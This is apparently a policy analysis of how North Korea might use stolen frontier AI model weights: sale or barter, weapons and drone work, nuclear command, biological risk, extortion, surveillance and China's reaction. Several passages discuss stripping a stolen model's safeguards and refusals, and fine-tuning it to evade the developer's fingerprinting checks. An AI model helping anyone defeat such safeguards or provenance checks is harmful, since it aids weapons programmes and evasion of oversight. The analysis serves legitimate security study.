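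Five of North Korea's seven known customers for complete missiles largely switched to buying factories, parts and materials, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011). Pakistan and Iran, which North Korea had taught to make missiles, then began marketing them too.

After one sale, the buyer could make any number of copies of the weights and would not need to buy parts from North Korea. To sell the same customer a newer model, North Korea would need to carry out another successful theft, which would be harder once the developer knew about the first. A Chinese buyer also would not pay North Korea for expertise in running large models.

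RUSI's *Profiting from Proliferation?* argues that North Korea may hold back its most advanced missile technology for fear that an adversary would obtain it and learn how to defeat it. That fear should be weaker for weights, because the adversary already has the model. North Korea's main loss would be secrecy. If a careless buyer revealed the theft to the developer, the developer could fix the software flaws that the model can find, and North Korea's hackers would lose some of their advantage.

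### Trading weights for chips, oil or protection

Barter with a friendly government would avoid several of these problems. Neither side would need a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, so there would be no payment to trace or freeze. Both governments would also expect to trade again, so each would have a reason not to cheat. North Korea has long traded this way. During the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, Iran paid for North Korean arms partly in crude oil.

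At the prices assumed earlier, North Korea could trade weights worth $100 million for 250 smuggled servers containing 2,000 modern accelerators, or for the use of 300 servers in a foreign data centre for 19 months. At an assumed $100 a barrel, it could instead get a million barrels of refined oil, twice what UN sanctions allow it to import in a year. The smuggled servers would probably be worth more to North Korea than cash, because it would need more than money to get that many accelerators across the border. They would also remain useful after the stolen model was out of date, since they could run newer free models.

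Russia would gain more from the weights than China would, but it has few chips to spare. It could more easily offer oil, air-defence systems or help with missiles and submarines. It already supplies North Korea with oil and military equipment, and North Korea has sent it shells, missiles and soldiers. Given this relationship, North Korea could hand over the weights as a favour and ask for something later.

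China could supply chips or hosting much more easily, but it has less reason to pay for the weights. If North Korea wanted hosting in return, it would have to agree on the terms before loading the model onto Chinese servers.

A government might also promise North Korea chips or oil in exchange for stealing a particular American model. The government could then deny involvement, as China and the Soviet Union could when North Korea acted as a go-between for their arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. The two sides would agree on the price before the theft, and the buyer could have servers ready, so the model would lose less of its lead over other models before the buyer could use it. There is no public evidence that anyone has proposed this, but it would suit North Korea better than stealing weights first and then looking for a buyer.

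## Weapons and military planning

North Korea could also give the model to its own weapons engineers and military planners. How much they gained would depend on what slows their work down now. A language model can read, calculate, write software and suggest designs, but it can't enrich uranium or carry out a flight test. If it speeds up only the desk work in a project, then:

*new project time = old project time × (1 − desk share + desk share ÷ speed-up)*

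Suppose that a free model doubles the speed of desk work and a stolen one makes it two and a half times as fast. If desk work takes up 60 percent of a year-long software project, the free model cuts the project to 8.4 months and the stolen one to 7.7, a difference of about three weeks. If it takes up 5 percent of a year-long construction project, the stolen model saves only two days more than the free one. These percentages are invented, but North Korea's weapons programmes also differ in how much of their work is desk work.

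### Nuclear material and warheads

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, so it doesn't need a model to explain how a nuclear weapon works. The size of its arsenal depends mainly on how much highly enriched uranium and plutonium it can make. In June 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a new enrichment plant and claimed that capacity for weapons-grade material had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) places the plant at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, and finds the claim plausible if the new plant counts towards the total. Counting it is generous, because workers were still fitting out the building in April 2026.

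One expert estimated from photographs that the plant has about 4,600 centrifuges. Another thought they could produce 100 to 200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight weapons. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that by late October North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to an older plant at Yongbyon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has had no access to the country since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images, which show a plant's buildings much better than its output.

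If a stolen model helped engineers get 5 percent more out of the new plant, they would gain 5 to 10 kg a year. By the same rule of thumb, that is less than half of what one weapon needs. North Korea already knows how to build another centrifuge hall, which would add far more.

A model might help more with warhead design. Kim wants "tactical" nuclear weapons, and North Korea may also try to put several warheads on one missile. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, so its engineers must rely more on calculation, and a model could help them write and check the software. But a simulation's accuracy depends on test data, and the stolen weights would include none of North Korea's data and presumably no secret American data either.

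North Korean scientists already use simpler AI in civilian nuclear research. In 2022, two Kim Il Sung University scientists and their colleagues published a method for arranging the fuel in a reactor so that no rod overheats, according to 38 North's early survey. They used a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible solutions, keeps the best and recombines them, and doesn't require a language model. The study concerned safety in a 1,000-megawatt power reactor, a size North Korea doesn't have. 38 North still suggests watching the scientists' work because their expertise could also be relevant to plutonium production.

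### Missiles and targeting

The main limit on North Korea's missile force is probably manufacturing. In June 2026 Kim ordered factories to increase their capacity for ballistic and cruise missiles 2.5-fold over five years, or about 20 percent a year. 38 North expects most of the extra missiles to carry conventional warheads. A model could help schedule production and look for defects, but the factories would still need materials, machine tools and trained workers.

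Missiles need testing to become accurate and reliable. North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russia upgraded them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026). A stolen model might have helped engineers find the faults sooner, but only if they had the records of those launches.

The Institute also thinks North Korea probably lacks the targeting infrastructure for precision strikes. To hit a mobile launcher or a ship, a military must find it, follow it and get its position to the missile crew in time. A model could search images faster than a person, but North Korea has few satellites or aircraft to take them. It could buy commercial images of fixed targets such as airfields, but ordinary analysts can find those targets without a model.

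North Korean state media often describe missiles as autonomous, which readers can easily mistake for a claim about AI. A short-range cruise missile tested in May 2026 supposedly had an "ultra-precision autonomous navigation system". 38 North takes this to mean inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from its own movement and has been used since the 1940s. After a rocket test in January, South Korean experts thought the emphasis on autonomy meant the weapon could resist jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026*.

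### Drones

Kim's interest in AI for drones is much better documented. He ordered mass production of suicide drones in November 2024 and watched tests of versions with AI in March 2025. On 29 October 2026, the day of the Binance theft, he visited North Korea's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones (ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026)). There he said that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). The mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers and American tanks.

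The pictures of the drones come from state media, and nobody outside North Korea can confirm how the drones found their targets. Yu Yong-weon, a member of the South Korean parliament's defence committee, thinks the drones "likely have rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets (Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*). This fits the simple visual tracking described in North Korean research papers. 38 North also thinks some of the country's military AI is at an early stage.

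A frontier model could not run on one of these drones, because it needs a server weighing more than 100 kg. The drone would carry a small vision network on a cheap chip. The stolen model would stay on the ground, where it could write control software, prepare training images and analyse test flights. Frontier models are very good at writing software, which is a large part of this work, but free models write good software too, so the theft might bring an improvement forward by weeks or a few months.

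Recognising a tank in a demonstration is much easier than finding one under camouflage and smoke while someone is jamming the drone. Engineers need recordings from real battlefields to build drones that work in those conditions. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, and South Korean intelligence says they have gained experience in drone and electronic warfare. Any recordings they brought home would probably help the drone programme more than a better model would.

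The war in Ukraine also shows roughly how much AI matters in drones, though some of the figures are doubtful. *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones* (Nover, 2025) cites Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian defence adviser, as saying that AI-powered drones carry out 80 percent of strikes. That seems too high, since human pilots still steered most drones at the time, and Bondar stressed that people were still needed.

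### Wargames and engineering design

North Korean researchers have tried to use AI in military planning. In 2022 a North Korean journal published a study of combat simulation by Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The program earned rewards for winning, landing a larger share of its artillery shells on the enemy and surviving longer. 38 North infers from these rewards that the researchers had tactical battles in mind, but calls the simulation embryonic. The Korean title refers to a "combat game", so the work may be closer to a computer game than to a planning tool.

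Unlike this program, a frontier model could play an American commander, turn a general's question into a scenario, and explain why a plan failed. A private model could also search stolen secret files and build exercises around them. A South Korean lawmaker said in 2017 that North Korean hackers had stolen 235 gigabytes of military files the year before, including wartime plans made with the United States.

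A wargame is most useful when it shows that a plan doesn't work, but a North Korean officer who reports this takes a personal risk. A model could also give a convincing account of a battle based on wrong assumptions about fuel, weather or morale. Free models have the same weakness and can already play the same roles in a wargame. A stolen model would add the most over free models where the documents are long and technical.

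Engineering design may offer a larger gain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in tests before their release in November 2026. North Korea often can't buy the parts a design calls for. An engineer with a capable model could try many designs that use available parts, then build only the best few. This would help with drones, radios and test equipment, where prototypes are cheap and failures matter little. It would help much less with a large rocket engine, because each prototype is expensive and the team still has to make and test it.

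### AI in nuclear command

In February 2026 a congress of North Korea's ruling party announced that every service of the armed forces would use AI to modernise its forces and battle plans. That includes the Strategic Force, which operates nuclear missiles. QOSHE's *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) warns that this could lead to inadvertent nuclear war. In May, South Korea released what it said was North Korea's revised constitution, which allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a state command body. The quoted clause does not mention AI, but it raises the question of whether a person or an AI system might make the decision if Kim could not.

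38 North thinks the clause almost certainly changed nothing in practice. A leader who commands nuclear forces can always delegate that power, and announcing it may deter an attack meant to kill him. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) gives the clause more weight, because mobile launchers hidden in remote areas could lose contact with Pyongyang. The Institute says at one point that Kim "should" delegate, but both its translation of the article and 38 North's use "may". Permission to delegate is much weaker evidence of a real change than an instruction to do so.

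There are good reasons to expect North Korea to make some use of AI in nuclear decisions. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's launchers and leaders if a nuclear attack seems likely, so Kim might have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use if the state judges that an attack on its leadership is near. To make that judgement, staff officers would have to read many incomplete reports very quickly, which is an obvious task for a language model. 38 North expects North Korea to experiment with AI-based command structures for its strategic forces.

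Kim is much less likely to let a model order a launch. He wants absolute control over the military, and he would have little reason to trust software stolen from an American company, which could have trained hidden behaviour into it. He could instead name a few loyal officers to order a launch if he died. Even a system that responds automatically to a loss of contact doesn't need a language model. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, and kept people in the launch process.

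The more realistic danger is bad advice. If a model reviewed the latest intelligence every hour and wrongly reported an imminent attack once in every 1,000 reviews, it would raise a false alarm about every six weeks. Officers would probably learn to ignore these alarms in quiet times, but they might believe one during a border clash or a large American exercise, especially if the alarm was based on a plausible pattern in real troop movements. North Korea could create this danger with a free model. A stolen one might make fewer mistakes, but officers might also check its answers less carefully.

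### Chemical and biological weapons

Much less is publicly known about North Korea's chemical and biological weapons programmes. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the US State Department says it has an offensive biological weapons programme. Several types of North Korean missile can carry either kind of weapon, according to 38 North.

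North Korea seems to have the knowledge it needs to make established chemical weapons. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport with VX, a nerve agent, and the United States blamed North Korea. A model would add little for a state that can already make such weapons. Biological work depends more on scarce expertise, including practical skills that scientists usually learn from one another, so AI could in principle help more there.

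The largest trial of this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a reassuring result. Over up to eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

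The group with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

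The trial is a poor guide to what North Korea could do with stolen weights, mainly because its participants were novices. They often could not tell when a model was wrong and did not always know what to ask next. A state programme has trained scientists who can catch mistakes and test the better suggestions. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Those models ran without safety classifiers, so a stolen model's lack of safeguards is a smaller difference than it would otherwise be.

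In one respect, the trial was easier than North Korea's task would be, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials that North Korea would have to get under sanctions.

Developers' own tests are more relevant to a current model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, placed it at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, with some uncertainty. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such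 tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

CB-1 is of little use for assessing the risk from a state, which can hire people with far more than a basic background. CB-2 is more relevant, but a state that already has some experts might benefit from a model that can't replace them. According to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic once had a threshold for this case, which a model would meet if it could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic decided in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 could not do this.

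Anthropic is more worried about its newer models. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". North Korea with stolen weights would be such an actor. MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on tests with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated advice. Those faults would matter less to a team led by a good scientist.

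In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026)). Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) reports that state-backed research groups were also involved. Anthropic could stop them because they were using Claude on its computers. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, lists classifiers, access controls and security against weight theft among the protections, but a successful theft would defeat all three.

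North Korea may have little use for a new biological weapon. It already has nuclear weapons for deterrence, and a biological weapon kept secret would not deter anyone. An infectious disease could also spread to its own population, which has poor health care. So although a stolen model could do the most harm in biology, North Korea seems more likely to use one for other purposes.

### What a small server at home could support

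Foreign hosting is a poor fit for weapons work because the host could read the engineers' questions. Limited domestic hardware is less of a problem here, since most of this work depends more on the quality of the model's output than on its volume. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, one modern server could complete about 40 long engineering tasks a day, at two million tokens each, and a design office would struggle to check that many. The entries below are judgements about what such a server could do and what work would remain for others.

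| Work | What one to four servers could do | What else North Korea would need |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and missile production | Plan work and analyse faults | Materials, machines and factories |
| Warhead and missile simulation | Write and check software | Other computers to run it, and test data |
| Drones | Write software and prepare training images | Parts, test flights and battlefield recordings |
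| Wargames | Create scenarios and play the enemy | Good intelligence and honest officers |
| Nuclear command | Summarise reports | Reliable sensors and communications |
| Biological research | Answer questions and plan experiments | Laboratories, materials and skilled staff |

A stolen model might stay ahead of free ones for about four months, while Kim's missile plan runs for five years. For drones and engineering design, a free model of similar ability would probably arrive before the engineers finished testing their first results. Biology could be an exception if developers of free models left dangerous material out of their training data. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals, so a stolen model that had this knowledge could keep its advantage for much longer.

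## Prestige, bargaining and control at home

North Korea could benefit from the weights without running them much. It could present the model as its own achievement, or demand concessions in exchange for not publishing the weights. It could also use the model to monitor and persuade its own population, although small free models can already do most of this.

### How state media presents AI

On 17 November 2026, a North Korean television channel showed Fountain of Wisdom, apparently the country's first AI chatbot. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built it with a Pyongyang software company and displayed it at a national technology exhibition in October, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). It answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. 38 North's analysts thought it was more likely to run on an open-weight model,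 such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than on one developed entirely in North Korea. The title of Harrison Dupré's *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (2026) overstates the evidence, because an exhibition and a television report don't show that ordinary people can use the chatbot.

State media have promoted home-made AI for years. In 2019 the state outlet Meari advertised North Korean face recognition and a phone that used it, Biometric Update reported. State media have also openly covered efforts to learn from American models. In February 2025 Voice of Korea, the state's international broadcaster, showed the university institute's study materials, which included a document on writing essays with GPT-4. A researcher there said the institute was teaching people how to master advanced technology and "adopt it as our own", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat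 for the US*. A state science magazine ran a feature on GPT-4 the same year (Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs*).

The boldest claims concern weapons. In September 2026 Kim Jong Un toured munitions factories and called for more AI and automation (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). The next month, state media reported the launch of a missile that supposedly used AI to change course at low altitude (Times of Suriname, *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI*). North Korean missiles have changed course at low altitude since 2019, and ordinary guidance systems can do this, so the maneuver is little evidence that the missile used AI.

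NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* concludes that the leadership sees AI as a way to strengthen state control. That may be right, but the passages it quotes from the party newspaper are only about national development.

### Passing off a stolen model as North Korean

With a frontier model, North Korea could make a much larger boast, because only American and Chinese companies build models at or near the frontier. The model would also fit an argument that North Korea's supporters already make. In February 2025 the *Choson Sinbo*, a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan, called DeepSeek's success a defeat for the United States and wrote that "technological superiority cannot be maintained through sanctions and blockades".

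The theft would add almost nothing to the regime's boasts at home, because most North Koreans cannot try a foreign model. State media could describe a free Chinese model as the best in the world, and few viewers would know otherwise.

Foreigners would be harder to impress. They would ask where North Korea got the tens of thousands of accelerators needed to train such a model, and they would want to use it themselves. Once they had access, the American developer could test whether the model was a copy.

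Suppose the developer finds 20 questions to which its model gives a particular odd answer half the time, while other models give that answer 5 percent of the time. A visitor to an exhibition in Pyongyang could memorise the questions and type them in. An exact copy would give at least six of the odd answers in 98 percent of tests, while an unrelated model would do so in about one test in 3,000. North Korea could fine-tune the model to change its habits, but it would not know which habits the developer was checking.

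A match would not quite prove theft, because a model distilled from the American one would behave in some of the same ways. The developer could distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one by checking how it divides text into tokens, since a distilled model usually keeps the tokenizer of the model it was built from.

Developers have identified copied models from their behavior before. In June 2024, a team of Stanford students withdrew an image-reading model after Chinese researchers showed that it was largely a copy of their own. The students' model could read characters on ancient bamboo strips, a skill the researchers had taught their model with unpublished data, and it made the same mistakes as the researchers' model.

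Getting caught would embarrass North Korea, and perhaps China and Russia too. The developer would learn of the theft and could start fixing the software flaws that the model can find. North Korea, which has denied most of the hacks attributed to it, would also have to explain how it got a stolen American model. It could avoid all this by showing the model only on television, but then few people abroad would believe the claim. Giving a free model a Korean name is a safer way to get most of the same prestige.

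### Threatening to publish the weights

North Korea could instead admit that it has the weights and ask for talks, sanctions relief or the return of frozen cryptocurrency. No state, including North Korea, is publicly known to have made such a threat, so the likely course of one has to be inferred from other kinds of extortion.

North Korea could easily prove that it had the weights by sending the developer a million of the model's trillion numbers. The developer could check them against the original file, and a match would leave no doubt. Such a small fragment would be useless to anyone else.

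North Korea may also have carried out a similar threat before. In November 2014 hackers demanded money from Sony Pictures, and later demanded that it cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. They published emails and unreleased films over several weeks. Sony cancelled the planned release but soon offered the film online and in a few hundred cinemas. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

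North Korea would give up its own advantage by publishing stolen weights, whereas the Sony files had little use to it except as leverage. The Sony hackers could also increase the pressure by releasing a few files at a time, but a tenth of a weights file would not run, so North Korea could not publish a little as a warning.

Publishing the whole file would do real damage. At the price assumed earlier, anyone could run a trillion-parameter model without safeguards for $24 an hour, and the developer could not recall it. North Korea's enemies would get the model too. That would matter little if the model were already on sale, because South Korea could already use it through the developer, but it would matter more if the model were unreleased. China and Russia would also get for free what North Korea might have sold or traded to them.

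The threat is therefore hard to believe when publishing would do the most harm. If the United States refused to pay, North Korea would gain nothing from publishing except a reputation for carrying out its threats, which is useful only if it expects to steal another model. Early on, it would also lose its whole lead over free models and risk retaliation. Five months into a six-month lead, it would have little of that lead left to lose, but publishing would also do less harm because free models would be only a month behind. The main exception is dangerous biological knowledge that free models lack, which could stay harmful for much longer.

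A threat to give the weights to one other government or a criminal group is more believable, since North Korea would keep much of its advantage and might get paid. But the United States could not tell whether North Korea had already shared the weights, so it would have little reason to pay for a promise not to share them.

The same difficulty applies to a promise to delete the weights, because nobody can show that no other copy exists. When British police took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data stolen from victims who had already paid. The United States could make regular payments for as long as the weights stayed private, which would give North Korea a continuing reason not to publish them. But the payments would also reward theft and make every developer a more attractive target.

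### Why nuclear bargaining has worked better

North Korea has sometimes obtained concessions for its nuclear programme, partly because outsiders could see some of what they were getting in return. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its reactor at Yongbyon while international inspectors watched, and the United States arranged deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October.

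North Korea can also show foreigners the capabilities it wants them to fear. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Copying a weights file takes hours and is invisible to satellites, whereas building another such hall takes years and leaves signs that satellites can detect.

Even so, nuclear inspection has never been complete, and North Korea has restarted facilities it once shut down. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, it offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging UN sanctions. The United States refused, partly because it believed there were other enrichment sites. Since the United States rejected a visible but partial concession, it would be very unlikely to lift sanctions in return for the deletion of one copy of a file. Lifting UN sanctions also requires a Security Council vote, and the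 model might be out of date by the time the members agreed.

North Korea doesn't seem to be looking for such a deal. In February 2026 Kim told the party congress that sanctions had held back the economy but that the country had "irreversibly" strengthened its position abroad, according to the Institute for the Study of War. 38 North's *North Korea Briefing* (2026) finds that Pyongyang has since hardened its stance towards Washington and prioritized ties with China and Russia. If it did return to talks, its nuclear weapons would give it far more to bargain with than the weights, which might at most win a small, quick concession, such as a meeting or a food shipment.

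### Surveillance and censorship

North Korea relies mainly on people to watch its population. 38 North's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024), which drew on interviews with 40 escapees and a survey of 100 residents, cites estimates that up to one in 20 North Koreans belongs to the surveillance system. That would be about 1.3 million people. The study also found face recognition in use and a growing state database of photographs and fingerprints, but it expressed doubt that the state could yet use all the data it collected.

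The amount of data is still growing. The Star's *North Korea is buying Chinese surveillance cameras* (April 2024) reported that streets and residential areas had no dense camera network, possibly because electricity was short and agents were plentiful. By late 2025, northern cities were getting more and better cameras, reportedly Chinese-made and apparently able to recognise faces, according to Isihimaru and Kang (2025). Even street food stalls in Pyongyang now accept electronic payments, according to 38 North's *More Than Smartphones* (2026), and each payment links a person to a place and time.

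Very little of this needs a frontier model. Small networks can recognise faces and analyse voices, and North Korea probably has working versions of both, according to the South Korean study that HRF summarised. Phone censorship is simpler still. According to Fortune (2025), North Korean phones replace the usual word for South Korea with "puppet state" as the user types. They also take a screenshot every five minutes, which requires no AI.

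Frontier models are also too slow to monitor everyone. Suppose that five million phones each produced 40 screenshots a day and the state could collect them all. At 1,000 tokens per image, they would total 200 billion tokens a day. A modern server can realistically write 80 million tokens a day. If it reads ten times as fast, North Korea would need 250 servers. A small model could sort the images first and pass on one in 10,000. One server running the large model could examine the remaining 20,000 images in under an hour, but a free model could examine them just as well in most cases.

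A stolen model might be more useful against the elite. One server could process 80,000 tokens a day about each of 10,000 senior officials, including their messages, payments and travel records. It might flag two generals with no official reason to meet who kept buying lunch in the same district. A better model would probably miss fewer such links and flag fewer innocent people. But the state would first have to bring the records together, and the staff who ran the system would learn a great deal about powerful people. 38 North found that the state is already increasing its surveillance of the security services, apparently to stop officers taking bribes. Officers who read the model's reports could still take bribes.

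*Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek 2024) argues that technology has become central to how the regime reinforces its rule. The evidence supports this for cameras, phones and databases, all of which North Korea obtained without a stolen frontier model.

### The politics of a foreign model

For propaganda at home, the regime would need a model that never produced unacceptable statements about the Kim family. American models are trained on text that North Korea bans, and they can produce statements that would put a North Korean who published them in serious danger. In February 2023, for example, ChatGPT generated an answer describing Kim Jong Un as a "cruel dictator" to some people and an important leader to others (Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT, Confused About Kim Jong-un*).

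Fine-tuning could teach a stolen model to praise Kim, but it would not reliably erase what the model had already learned, which an unusual question might bring out. Chinese models have a milder form of the same problem. HRF warns that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 may reflect the Chinese Communist Party's censorship, which would suit North Korea on some subjects but not on others, such as China's market reforms.

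North Korea's chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, shows how the regime handles this risk. A separate program appears to check each question before the chatbot answers, and an on-screen warning bans political and "uncultured" questions and makes users responsible for misuse. Kim Min-jung, a South Korean expert quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), thinks the state wants to satisfy people's curiosity through a channel it controls before they turn to foreign media.

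A stolen frontier model would be a poor choice for that channel. Its weights contain far more information about the outside world than a small model's, including South Korean wages, foreign accounts of the Korean War and the plots of banned television dramas. Anyone who got past the filter could ask about them without an internet connection.

The regime could more safely use the model to write propaganda for foreigners, since officials could check each text before publishing it. Free models can already write fluent English and South Korean-style Korean, so the main gain from a stolen one would be fewer mistakes in tone. The regime would probably let only a few trusted officials use the stolen model, and give the public a smaller one that knows less.

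## When China would step in

China is North Korea's largest trading partner, provides one of its two links to the global internet and hosts most of its IT workers abroad, so it could make almost any use of a stolen model harder. But Beijing has never publicly had to deal with stolen frontier weights in North Korea, so outsiders can only infer its response from how it has handled North Korea's hackers, traders and weapons.

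### A rule for when a patron acts

A patron has reasons to step in and reasons to look away. It should act when:

*expected harm to itself + outside pressure for doing nothing > cost of acting + gain from tolerating the use*

These quantities have no common unit, but rough scores show how the rule works. Suppose Chinese officials give a hacking operation 2 points for expected harm to China, 3 for outside pressure and 1 for what China gains by tolerating it. A private warning with drawbacks worth 1 point passes the test, because 2 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Expelling the hackers, with drawbacks worth 5 points, fails it, because 2 + 3 is less than 1 + 5. The rule therefore helps predict both whether China would act and how far it would go.

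The table lists the possible steps from mildest to most severe. The costs are judgements.

| Step | Effect on North Korea | Cost to China | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Small, unless Pyongyang feared something worse | Almost none | Only the two governments |
| Demand for a copy | Loss of exclusive use | Resentment, and a scandal if it leaked | Probably only the two governments |
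| Cutting off hosting or network access | Stops a model in China and hampers hackers who work through Chinese networks | Some influence lost to Russia | The hosting company, perhaps foreign analysts |
| Arrests or expulsions | Loss of skilled people and their income | A serious quarrel | Foreign governments, sooner or later |
| Public sanctions | Less trade or fuel | A rift with an ally, and a risk of unrest there | Everyone |

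A demand for a copy would limit North Korea's use only if Beijing attached conditions, since Pyongyang could keep running its own copy.

China would need to take different steps to protect itself from harm than to relieve US pressure. A private warning to North Korea might protect Chinese networks, but it would not satisfy the United States, which would not know about it. Public sanctions could satisfy the United States even if North Korea kept running the model.

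China would achieve little by acting late. Suppose the model is four months ahead of free models when North Korea gets it running, and its value in any month is proportional to the lead that remains. Ending North Korea's use of it after one month would prevent 56 percent of the total benefit, but doing so after three months would prevent only 6 percent. A government that needed weeks to confirm the facts and agree on a response might conclude that nothing beyond a warning was worth the effort.

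China would also have to know that North Korea had the model. Its officials could find a copy in a Chinese data centre, but they might never learn of one on a server in Pyongyang unless an informant or a foreign government told them.

### What China wants from North Korea

China has long wanted to avoid a war or a collapse in North Korea, either of which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to it. It cares less about nuclear disarmament. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026 for the first time since 2019, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that he and Kim Jong Un did not discuss the North's nuclear weapons. ISW interprets this as China's tacit acceptance of the weapons. Xi could have raised the subject privately, but he evidently did not make disarmament a condition for better relations. In April, trade between the two countries had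 reached its highest monthly level since November 2017.

Beijing also competes with Moscow for influence over North Korea. According to ISW, North Korean state media covered Russia much more than China until early 2026, when the coverage became more even. 38 North sees a renewed effort in Pyongyang to restore ties with China but leaves open how far they will recover. If China punished North Korea during this effort, Kim could turn back to Russia, which makes any step stronger than a warning riskier for Beijing.

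The rivalry between China and Russia has limits. Their military aircraft flew an 11th joint long-range patrol in June and entered South Korea's air defence zone. In November, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump talked for more than an hour about subjects including nuclear arms, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). If China and Russia acted together, North Korea could not escape one by moving its servers to the other, but nobody has reported that the three leaders discussed such cooperation.

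China's strongest leverage over North Korea is economic. It accounts for well over 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade and supplies most of its oil, but restricting either could cause the instability that Beijing wants to avoid. Border controls are better suited to the problem. The South Korean think tank INSS, cited by ISW, found that North Korea gets graphics cards through illicit networks in countries such as China. The cards include the Tesla P100, a data-centre accelerator from 2016. Chinese customs officers could make modern servers much harder to get by searching more trucks, and Beijing would not have to announce anything. Once the servers were in Pyongyang, China would have only less targeted options, such as restricting trade or oil.

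### China's AI industry and the dispute with Washington

Chinese developers are only months behind the American frontier, so a stolen model would be useful to China but not transformative. The industry needs chips more. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the September summit in Washington. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the main threats to better relations.

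Stolen American weights are especially awkward for Beijing because of its dispute with Washington over distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. If investigators found a stolen American model in a Chinese data centre, Washington would have much stronger evidence for its complaint that China copies American models, even if only North Koreans had used the stolen one. That gives Beijing a reason to keep such a model off Chinese servers, or at least well hidden. A public crackdown would also be awkward, because Washington would ask why China did not treat its own companies as strictly.

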